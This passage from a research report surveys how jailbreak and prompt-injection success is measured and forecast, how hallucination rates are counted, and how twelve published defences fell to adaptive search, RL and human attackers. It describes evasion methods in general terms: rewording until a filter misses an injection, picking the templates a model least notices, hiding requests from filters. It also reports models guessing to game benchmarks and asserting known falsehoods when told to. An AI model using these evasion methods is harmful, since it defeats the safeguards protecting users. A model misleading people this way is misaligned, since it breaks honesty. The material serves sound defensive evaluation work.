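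An attack's success rate on one try therefore doesn't determine its success rate over many, and even the ranking of attacks can change. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on the model GPT-4.1-mini. The one that made random changes to the text did worse on a single try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

### An attacker who learns

Both calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing from a failed try. A lock with 20 possible combinations, numbered 1 to 20, opens on the first guess 5% of the time. Someone who guesses at random, repeats included, opens it within 20 tries 64% of the time. Someone who crosses off each failed number is certain to open it within 20. Someone who is also told whether the right number is higher or lower can always open it within five. All three have the same success rate on the first try, so a tester who measures only that rate can't distinguish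 them.

The attacks behind the Opus 4.5 figures were closer to random guessing. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that Gray Swan used existing attacks, chosen because they had worked against several models. It expects determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to do better. Anthropic also tested the model on coding tasks against an adaptive attacker. Without extended reasoning, the attacker succeeded 0.7% of the time on one attempt and 17.5% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the rate within 200 would have been about 75%. Evidently some of the attacker's goals were hard enough to outweigh whatever it learned, but the two measured rates alone can't show how much it learned.

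### Forecasting from small tests

If these curves are regular, a developer can run a cheap test and forecast the result of an expensive attack. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tried this on models that newer ones have since replaced. Their attack made random changes to the surface of a request, such as its capitalisation, and took no guidance from failures. A single plain request succeeded on 0.6% of 159 goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 10,000 altered versions of each succeeded on 78%. The researchers fitted the curve

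−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. They chose this form because the data lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and it assumes that the line continues. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they forecast the success rate at up to 10,000 and were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates, which is the more dangerous direction.

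Feng and colleagues derived a similar curve from the Beta distribution. Their preferred method estimates α from a small test of n tries per goal and then scales the share of goals that survived it:

surviving share after N tries = surviving share after n tries × (n/N)^α

For example, if 40% of goals survive 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 20% should survive 1,000. In the paper's forecasts of 1,000 tries from 100, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. According to the paper, the fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and list of goals. A developer who changes any of these has to fit the curve again.

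The Beta distribution doesn't fit every case. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, attacks achieved some goals on nearly every try but never achieved many others in 100 tries. The model therefore needed a group of goals with zero chance of success, which puts a ceiling on the forecast. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also uses a curve that levels off as the attacker uses more computing power. But a small test can't establish that such a ceiling is real. By the 3/n rule, 100 failures in a row rule out only success chances above about 3%. An attack with a 0.1% chance of success per try has about a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 tries.

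Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derived what happens at very large k. They assume that the chance of a safe reply varies between goals up to some maximum, which they write as e^(−μ), and that the share of goals near the maximum follows a power law with exponent ν. The result is

surviving share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

where C is a constant. If some goals are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the maximum is 1, μ is zero, and only the power of k remains. This is the slow, polynomial case. If an attack gives even the hardest goal some minimum chance of success, the exponential factor eventually takes over. With a minimum of 1% per try, fewer than 1% of goals survive 500 tries.

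Halder and colleagues found the slow curve when they sampled small open models repeatedly without an attack. The surviving share fell faster when they added text optimised by a search program to weaken refusals. For a stronger OpenAI model, the surviving share stayed close to a power law even under attack. Halder and colleagues report how well the formula fits the measured curves, but give no error for forecasts beyond the measured range.

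*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the crossover. Biroli attacked two small Qwen models with up to 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after several hundred, with no sign of settling. A fixed power law fitted to a small test would therefore understate what a patient attacker achieves, as it did in some of Hughes and colleagues' forecasts. Biroli instead assumes that the logarithm of the success chance follows a bell curve across requests, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. Fitted on 100 variations per request, the bell curve forecast the surviving share at larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2 on average, while the Beta method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2 on the two Qwen models.

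Biroli argues that the crossover may come from the length of the list. On any finite list, almost every goal eventually falls, and the average then depends on the single hardest one, whose chance of survival shrinks exponentially. In Biroli's tests, the crossover came later on longer lists, as this explanation predicts. However, those tests used only random variations, while Halder and colleagues saw the crossover with optimised text, so the tests don't settle whether list length explains that result too.

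A judge's false positives also accumulate with the number of tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, then after 1,000 tries it will have wrongly recorded a success on about 63% of the goals the attack never achieved. Hughes and colleagues read every flagged reply for this reason. On one of the models in Biroli's experiments, human reviewers agreed with 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of a stricter judge's. The forecasts were about equally accurate with either judge, but the success rates they were based on did not measure the rate of real harm.

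A developer with millions of users faces a different forecasting problem, because most requests arrive only once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely the worst of these requests would be to draw a harmful reply. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They then calculated the probability p that each request would draw a particular harmful reply. A test with 1,000 requests shows how high p is for the worst 1 in 1,000, but a service that receives 100,000 requests will probably get one with a higher p.

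To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

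Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst request's probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The line is fitted to only ten data points, and a different test set can shift it considerably. The method also assumes that users' requests come from the same distribution as the test's. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their requests to the model, which would break that assumption.

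### What the impossibility theorems assume

Some theorists argue that any failure rate above zero is unsafe against an adversary. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) prove that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. They conclude that training that makes a behaviour rarer without eliminating it leaves the model open to attack.

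The proof treats the model as a blend of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. Each sentence in the prompt that is more typical of the bad component shifts weight towards it. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence is twice as likely to come from it as from the good one. Twenty such sentences multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million, so the two components are then about equally likely to produce the reply. The proof holds only if the components differ enough for some sentences to be more typical of one than the other, and if the prompt can be as long as necessary.

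*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that separate filters, which don't depend on the model's own behaviour, also have limits, whether they read prompts or replies. The result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems take impractically long to solve. It also assumes that whoever builds the filter has only black-box access to the model. The basic idea is that a request can be hidden in a form that the model has enough computing power to decode but the filter does not, so the filter can't distinguish it from a harmless message.

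Neither result shows that every practical defence is easy to break. Wolf and colleagues prove that a suitable prompt exists, but not how many queries an outsider would need to find it, so a defence may still work if the search takes too long. A developer can also limit the length of prompts or close the accounts of people who keep probing. The filter theorem shows that no efficient filter can protect certain models, but not that every deployed model can read what its filter can't. A developer can avoid the theorem's assumptions by running a filter that is as powerful as the model or that reads the model's internal workings. The developer can also block any message the filter can't interpret, though this causes more false refusals.

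The effort an attack takes therefore has to be measured by experiment. Experiments so far suggest that giving a model more computing power can make attacks harder, but not reliably. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, when attacker resources were fixed, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model used more computing power on its answer. Stronger attackers still did better, and on one ambiguous task the success rate rose before it fell. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) found that extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust and barely helped OpenAI's o3-mini.

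### Failures that happen together

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to misuse a model whose average attack success rate is 5%. If their results are independent, about 50 of them succeed, and the number almost always falls between 30 and 70. But suppose there is a 5% chance that someone finds and shares a universal jailbreak, which lets all 1,000 succeed, and that otherwise nobody does. The average is still 5%, but the model most likely gives no harmful answers and otherwise gives 1,000.

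Which case is worse depends on the harm. If a single success could cause a catastrophe, independent failures are worse, because at least one failure is almost certain. If the developer can cope with 50 harmful answers but not with 1,000, the shared jailbreak is worse. A developer that knows only the average failure rate can't tell which case it is in.

Zou and colleagues warn of "correlated failures across different AI systems". They found that attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, particularly models from the same developer. A single attack template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded on 58% of goals against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% against each of Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

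The same problem affects developers who combine several defences. If a model and its filter each miss 5% of attacks, only 0.25% get past both when the misses are independent, but 5% do when the same attacks fool both. The developer has to test the two together to measure the combined rate, because multiplying the separate rates is only valid if the misses are independent.

Correlation between results also weakens the evidence from a set of tests with no failures. If the average correlation is ρ, then n tests carry roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 1%, 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 97 independent ones, and the 3/n bound rises from 0.1% to about 3%. This correction still can't account for a universal jailbreak that every test has missed.

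## Measurements on sampled questions: hallucination rates

Someone who asks a chatbot what year a bridge opened usually wants the right answer and isn't looking for a question it will get wrong. Testers can therefore use a hallucination rate to predict how often users will get false answers, provided users ask the kinds of questions the testers asked.

### How testers count false answers

The simplest tests use short factual questions with known answers. A grader, often another language model, marks each reply as right, wrong or declined. These tests are easy to repeat, but graders make mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that a model grader may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

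For longer answers, such as biographies, testers can split the text into claims and check each one against a reliable source. For summaries, they check the claims against the original document, so a true claim still counts as unsupported if the document doesn't contain it.

Developers can also sample the questions that users ask, or write imitations of them. This gives the most direct forecast of what users will experience. However, real questions have no answer key, and outsiders can't repeat a test based on private conversations.

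Testers also have to choose what to divide by when they calculate a hallucination rate. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30. Each of its 70 answers contains five factual claims, and each wrong answer contains exactly one false claim.

| Denominator | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claims | 10 ÷ 350 | 2.9% |
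| All questions | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Attempted questions | 10 ÷ 70 | 14.3% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |

Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly shows how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adopted this definition when it launched AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of knowledge and hallucination. This rate can rise even if the number of wrong answers stays the same. If the model in the example learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it would still give 10 wrong answers, but its rate would double to 50%.

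A low error rate per claim can also mean a high error rate per document. In another test by Artificial Analysis (2026), models extract facts from papers, invoices and other documents, and a model gets credit for a document only if all 15 answers are right. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 26% of the documents would have at least one wrong answer.

### The latest figures

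In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised AA-Omniscience, removing questions that were public or had become too easy for models, correcting ambiguous ones and adding new ones. According to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the new version, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That condition excludes models that get a low rate by declining almost everything. If Carbon answered half the questions correctly, a 4.2% rate on the other half would mean it answered 2.1% of all questions wrongly.

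Other reports disagree about Carbon. 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts Carbon's hallucination rate at 11%, up from 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. However, Martindale (2026) reports in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that benchmarks show Carbon is the model least likely to hallucinate. The figures may come from different tests or settings. Until someone reconciles them, the difference between 4.2% and 11% fairly indicates how uncertain Carbon's rate is.

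Even the higher figure would be a large improvement on the start of the year. Voss cites the Stanford AI Index for 2026, in which Grok 4.2 had the lowest hallucination rate of 25 models on AA-Omniscience, at about 22%. The comparison is loose because Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions. Lower hallucination also helped Google catch up with its competitors. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists it as one of two reasons the model gained on Artificial Analysis' overall index.

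Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 a combined score of 48, the highest on the revised benchmark until Carbon took first place a day later. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model could score 48 by answering 48% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, for a hallucination rate of zero, or by answering 70% correctly and 22% wrongly, for a rate of 73%.

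OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a hallucination rate of 7% on a test of simple summaries by Vectara, a software company, according to Voss. OpenAI has since released several newer models. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash did better, at 3.3%. The test gives the model the relevant document, so it measures how faithfully the model uses a text and reveals little about how much it knows. The 7% is not comparable with Carbon's 4.2%.

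In its system cards, Anthropic compares its models' hallucination with that of earlier models, describing Claude Sonnet 5, for example, as markedly improved on Sonnet 4.6. No major developer appears to have promised to keep its hallucination rate below a fixed figure. xAI's former 50% limit on the MASK benchmark applied to lying, not to honest mistakes. A developer promising a limit on hallucination would have to specify the questions and the denominator. Otherwise, a model like the one in the example could pass at 2.9% or fail at 25%, depending on how the rate was calculated.

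Records of actual harm don't give the missing rate. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. The tracker doesn't count filings in which lawyers used AI and every citation was real. The increase may therefore reflect wider use of AI or more judges checking citations, and the hallucination rate could have fallen over the same period.

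### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model can learn to tell valid spellings from invalid ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. The researchers also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained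 model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are usually scored works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always scores better on average.

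Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One declines when unsure and scores 60. The other always guesses, so it scores about 64 and ranks higher despite giving about 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

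Access to a search engine reduces hallucination but does not remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues also doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

The paper makes an argument about incentives and supports it with a survey of benchmarks. It does not test the argument by training one model under the old scoring and another under a new one. A recent Claude model shows the trade-off, whatever its cause. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has to answer without looking anything up, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. A benchmark that counts only right answers would score Mythos 5.1 higher despite the additional wrong answers.

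### A threshold based on the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

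Putting both terms over 1 − t gives

[p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t] / (1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t, zero when they are equal, and negative when p is below t, so the model gains from answering only when its confidence exceeds the target. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the paper gives the penalty as 2, but the formula gives 3. At t = 0 there is no penalty for mistakes, as in the usual scoring.

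The same formula gives a confidence threshold for answering. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its confidence p exceeds c/(1 + c). In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, it should always guess. If a wrong answer about a drug dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 95%. If the model's confidence is also accurate, fewer than 5% of the answers it gives will be wrong in the long run, so the harm done by an error has set a 1-in-20 limit on the error rate.

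Kalai and colleagues claim less about how to choose t. They write that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary targets as long as the instructions state them. A model can then adjust how often it declines, and a single model may be the best at every target. If the penalty is hidden, the developer has to guess how cautious the model should be.

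Changing the penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5, and that its net accuracy score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. Ten additional answers, five right and five wrong, would leave the score unchanged at a target of 50% but lower it by 40 points at a target of 90%.

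The method fails if the model misjudges its own confidence. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. A tester can look for this by setting several targets and checking whether the model's error rate falls as the target rises.

Some benchmark designers have moved in this direction. AA-Omniscience's combined score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a target of 50%. But hallucination makes up only 5% of Artificial Analysis's overall index, compared with 10% for accuracy on the same questions. The company's Decision Index goes further by using the model's stated confidence to determine how far above 50 out of 100 a right answer scores and how far below 50 a wrong one scores. One of its tests also words the "I don't know" option in ten different ways, so that a model can't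 do well just by recognising a familiar phrase.

### Planting a false detail

All of these measurements rely on the question itself being sound. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested models on unsound questions in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short descriptions of patients, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease that doesn't exist. They gave the descriptions to six language models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

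The models hallucinated 66% of the time on average, with individual rates from 50% to 82%. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced the average to 44% and the rate for the best model, GPT-4o, from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much replies vary, made no significant difference. Shorter descriptions produced slightly more hallucinations than longer ones.

The warning helps, but a hospital could not rely on it, because even the best model still accepted nearly a quarter of the invented details. The warning might also make a model reject details that are true. To measure how often that happens, a tester would need to give the same warning with descriptions that contain nothing false, just as a test of refusals needs harmless requests.

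The 66% is about 16 times Carbon's 4.2%, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much planting a false detail increases hallucination, because the models are more than a year apart and performed different tasks. The two tests also count different events. Carbon's figure covers errors a model makes unprompted, while Omar and colleagues measured how often a model fails to notice an error someone else has planted. Without the planted detail, the rate in their study would be close to zero by definition, since a model can't elaborate on an invented blood test that nobody has mentioned.

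A more capable model isn't necessarily better at noticing an invented detail. Respan, a software company, describes a 2026 follow-up in *npj Digital Medicine* that ran the same test on GPT-5. Without a warning, GPT-5 accepted the invented detail 65% of the time, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced both models. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that Omar recommends using such data to check whether the next generation does better.

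These rates may not predict anything about ordinary medical use. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review of such studies, classifies the test as not mimicking real-world use, because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. The objection is reasonable, since few patient records mention a disease that doesn't exist, but records do contain copying errors, and patients misremember test results. The 66% is a poor forecast of how often doctors will receive false answers, but it is better evidence of what may happen once a false detail is in the record.

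It also doesn't show the worst a determined person could do, because the descriptions were a static attack set. An adaptive attack would probably succeed more often.

False material can also reach a model through documents it looks up. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test with 500 patient descriptions, in which a model has to choose between an authentic clinical guideline and an altered copy. A model choosing at random would pick the altered copy half the time, so a 50% error rate would mean that the model couldn't tell the two apart. An attacker who controls the computer running a model can induce hallucination without false documents. Yocam, Vaidyan and Wang (2026), in *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*, did this in small open models by amplifying the internal activity associated with false answers.

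A test of factual knowledge would not detect whether a model accepts false premises or makes false statements when instructed to. Some developers test for false premises separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists resistance to false premises alongside measures of hallucination, and reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly all of them. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt told it to and the harm seemed low.

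### From the test to everyday use

A measured hallucination rate is an average over the topics in the test. Suppose a model gives false answers to 2% of questions about well-known facts and 30% of questions about obscure ones. If 10% of the test questions are obscure, its measured rate is 4.8%. A local historian who asks about obscure facts half the time will get false answers to 16% of questions from the same model. Benchmarks can also overstate the rate that users encounter. When Artificial Analysis removes questions that have become too easy, the benchmark gets better at separating models but less like everyday use, where many questions are easy.

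False premises can enter the forecast in the same way. If a share q of questions contains a false detail, then

overall rate = (1 − q) × unprovoked rate + q × rate with a false detail

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model hallucinates on 4% of questions without a false detail and 66% of questions with one. If 1 question in 100 contains a false detail, the overall rate is 4.6%, so 4% is still a good forecast. If 1 in 10 does, the rate is 10.2%. A hospital can estimate the share of questions with false details by checking a sample of its records, and can update the forecast if the records get worse. But someone who wants false answers can put a false detail in every question and get them 66% of the time, however low the rate is on questions without one.

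## Controlled experiments: the same defence under fixed and adaptive attack

Researchers can test the same defence twice, first with a static attack set and then with an adaptive attack, to measure how far the static result differs from what a determined attacker could achieve.

Computer scientists learned to compare defences under fixed and adaptive attack by working on image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) broke defences published at leading conferences, often with variants of simple, well-known attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed collection of altered images gave it little protection against new alterations. Generating new alterations against the classifier throughout its training protected it better, but only against the types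 of alteration used.

Research on language models has largely ignored this history, according to Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### Four kinds of attacker

Every attack in the study follows the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, scores the system's responses, selects the most promising inputs, and uses them to update how it produces the next batch. The four kinds of attacker differ in what they search over and what feedback they receive.

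The gradient attacker has full access to the model. It calculates which changes to individual tokens, the word fragments a model reads, would make a harmful reply more likely. Such attacks are still unreliable on text, and the team used this one against only one defence. The reinforcement-learning attacker is itself a language model. It submits an input, sees the response and a score, and revises its input over five rounds. It runs 32 of these sessions per goal, and training then makes it more likely to repeat the approaches that scored well. It also reads a description of how the defence works, taken from the defence's own paper.

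The search attacker keeps a varied pool of past attempts and has a language model rewrite some of them. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10. The attacker can query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 contestants who wrote their inputs on a web page and watched the system's reasoning and actions as it responded.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much computation that takes. They would still count a defence as secure if breaking it took more computation than current technology can deliver, as with good encryption, but not if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day.

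### What happened to the twelve defences

The search attacker targeted eight of the defences on AgentDojo, where a model uses tools such as email. Software checks whether the model carried out the attacker's task. For these eight, the table gives the share of goals the attacker achieved. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with a defence trained into it. The other seven defences protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no defence in place, static attacks achieved 30% of goals against that model and search achieved 100%.

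| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted material | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | adds an instruction optimised to prevent jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on known jailbreaks | – | 100% |
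| StruQ | trains the model on known injections | – | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | trains the model on known injections | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | filters untrusted material | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filters untrusted material | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | filters untrusted material | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | filters untrusted material | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the material stops a model from repeating a secret key | – | over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
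| MELON | reruns the task without the user's request and compares the actions | 0% | 89% |

For the four defences with a dash, the comparison is with the weaker attacks in their original papers. The original papers for most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign's developers, for instance, reported 2%.

Some of the static rates in the table are far from zero, so even a static test would have given reason not to use Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues also report a static rate as low as 1% for the prompting defences, but they measured it with Spotlighting running on top of Meta SecAlign. The search attacker succeeded on 99% of goals against that combination.

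Knowing the defence helped the attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attacker got past the MELON defence on 76% of goals with no information about it, and on 95% with knowledge of its paper and implementation.

These comparisons change more than the attacker's ability to adapt. The static attack gets one try with one template, while the search gets up to 800, so the difference in results is partly due to the number of tries. The search also had access to each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service could hide. The only measure of effort is the number of queries before the first success. Among the goals the search achieved, the median was between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The study doesn't report how much money or time the attacks took. The rates are also not comparable across all twelve defences, because the benchmarks differ.

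Developers often combine defences, but the study tested them one at a time, except in the runs that added another defence to Meta SecAlign. PIGuard helped most, cutting the search attacker's success from 96% to 64% of goals. It may resist attacks partly because it blocks too much, since Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence and only 39% with PIGuard.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material. Most of the attacks they chose would be bound to fail against such systems, because hidden instructions can't change a plan that already exists. But these systems suit only some tasks, because an assistant can't plan how to do what an email asks before reading it.

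### People against the search program

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes, and contestants beat every challenge. Nasr and colleagues could compare the contestants with the search attacker on 29 scenarios. The search attacker succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one contestant succeeded on each.

This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. So an automated attack may be about as good as a strong individual and still miss weaknesses that a crowd would find.

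The contest also shows that a defence's measured effect depends heavily on whether a tester counts successful attempts or achieved goals. On one task, 11.1% of contestants' attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning and no defence, compared with 0.4% when MELON was added. MELON reduced the per-attempt success rate by more than 95%, but at least one contestant still achieved the goal.

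### Feedback or just more tries?

An attacker who tries 800 times may succeed by luck, without learning from the failures. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of learning. They had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password or approve a paper it should reject. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the earlier responses, while the defending model started fresh each round.

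After one round, attackers had achieved none of their goals against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1.0% of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and still rising. (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.) The rise alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned. With a 1% chance of success per try, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed about 14% of the time, which is close to Gemini's result.

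A control on three of the scenarios provides better evidence. Jain and colleagues gave one attacker its previous attempts and the responses to them, and withheld these from another. Each had 15 tries per goal. The attacker with the history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs and the one without it in none, so in these scenarios, at least, success depended on feedback.

Jain and colleagues resent the inputs from 62 successful runs unchanged, as a static test would. The attacks worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 12% on the other two. A developer who tests a new model on attacks that worked on an older one may therefore record a low rate because the attacks are better suited to the older model. Attacks also transferred more often from GPT-5.4 to Gemini (26 of 36 trials) than from Gemini to GPT-5.4 (6 of 114).

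### A newer model that did worse

Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tests more recent models. Its fixed templates almost never worked against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while adaptive search did far better. The search succeeded on 5.0% of goals against Fable 5 and 8.8% against the newer Fable 5.1. The success rate of the single persuasive rewording, which uses no feedback, rose much more, from 0.4% to 7.6%.

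Anthropic's changes to Fable may not entirely explain the reversal, because Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 and did not retest Fable 5 with it. A better attack-writing model would raise the success rate even if the two Fable models were equally robust. But it would not explain why the search did worse on child-safety requests, where its success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Fable 5.1 is probably weaker than Fable 5 in some areas and stronger in others, but the study can't establish by how much. Franco did not run the fixed templates on Fable 5.1, so it is unknown whether a static test would have detected the change.

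Feedback also seems to have mattered less here than in Jain and colleagues' control. Against both Fable models, slightly more than half of the search's successes came at its first step, before it had received any reply. The attacks still had an advantage over the templates, because a model had written each one for its particular goal. Static tests can miss a weakness just because their wording is old.

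### Why defences fail on new attacks

Many developers train a model or filter on examples of known attacks, or tune an instruction until it blocks them, and then test the defence on similar attacks. The defence can score well by overfitting, which means learning features peculiar to the examples instead of what makes an input an attack. In most machine learning applications, a partly overfitted system is still useful on ordinary inputs. Nasr and colleagues point out that developers can't rely on this in security, because attackers look for inputs unlike the examples.

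*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to what the defences check. A filter checks whether text resembles an injection, so an attacker can reword the text until it no longer does, while still asking for the same action. The filter would be harder to evade if it checked whether the action served the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

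Training on adaptive attacks doesn't automatically solve this. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks generated by a program trained with reinforcement learning. Once the program found a technique that worked, it kept producing variations of it, and most of its attacks followed two templates. The trained model resisted attacks that followed those templates, but its failure rate on a family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

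An attacker can exploit a narrow defence without inventing a new attack. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied how often models notice that material they are reading contains an injection. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of the runs in which the model warned of an injection and 63% of those in which it didn't, so a developer might want to use the warnings as an alarm. They then simulated an attacker who knows which model is the target, tries three to six published templates on it, and keeps the one the model notices least often. In new runs, this reduced the share of injections that GPT-5.4 noticed from 22.6% to 3.0%.

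The choice of template did not lower the warning rate of any other model in the study, because those rates were already at their lowest. Fewer warnings also don't necessarily mean more harm. When Bhatti and Vaddina calculated the effect of having a second model take over whenever the first raised no alarm, the harm depended mainly on how well the second model resisted the attack.

### Automated judges

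An attack can also appear to succeed by exploiting a flaw in the judge. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing a real weakness in the defence. They checked all successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

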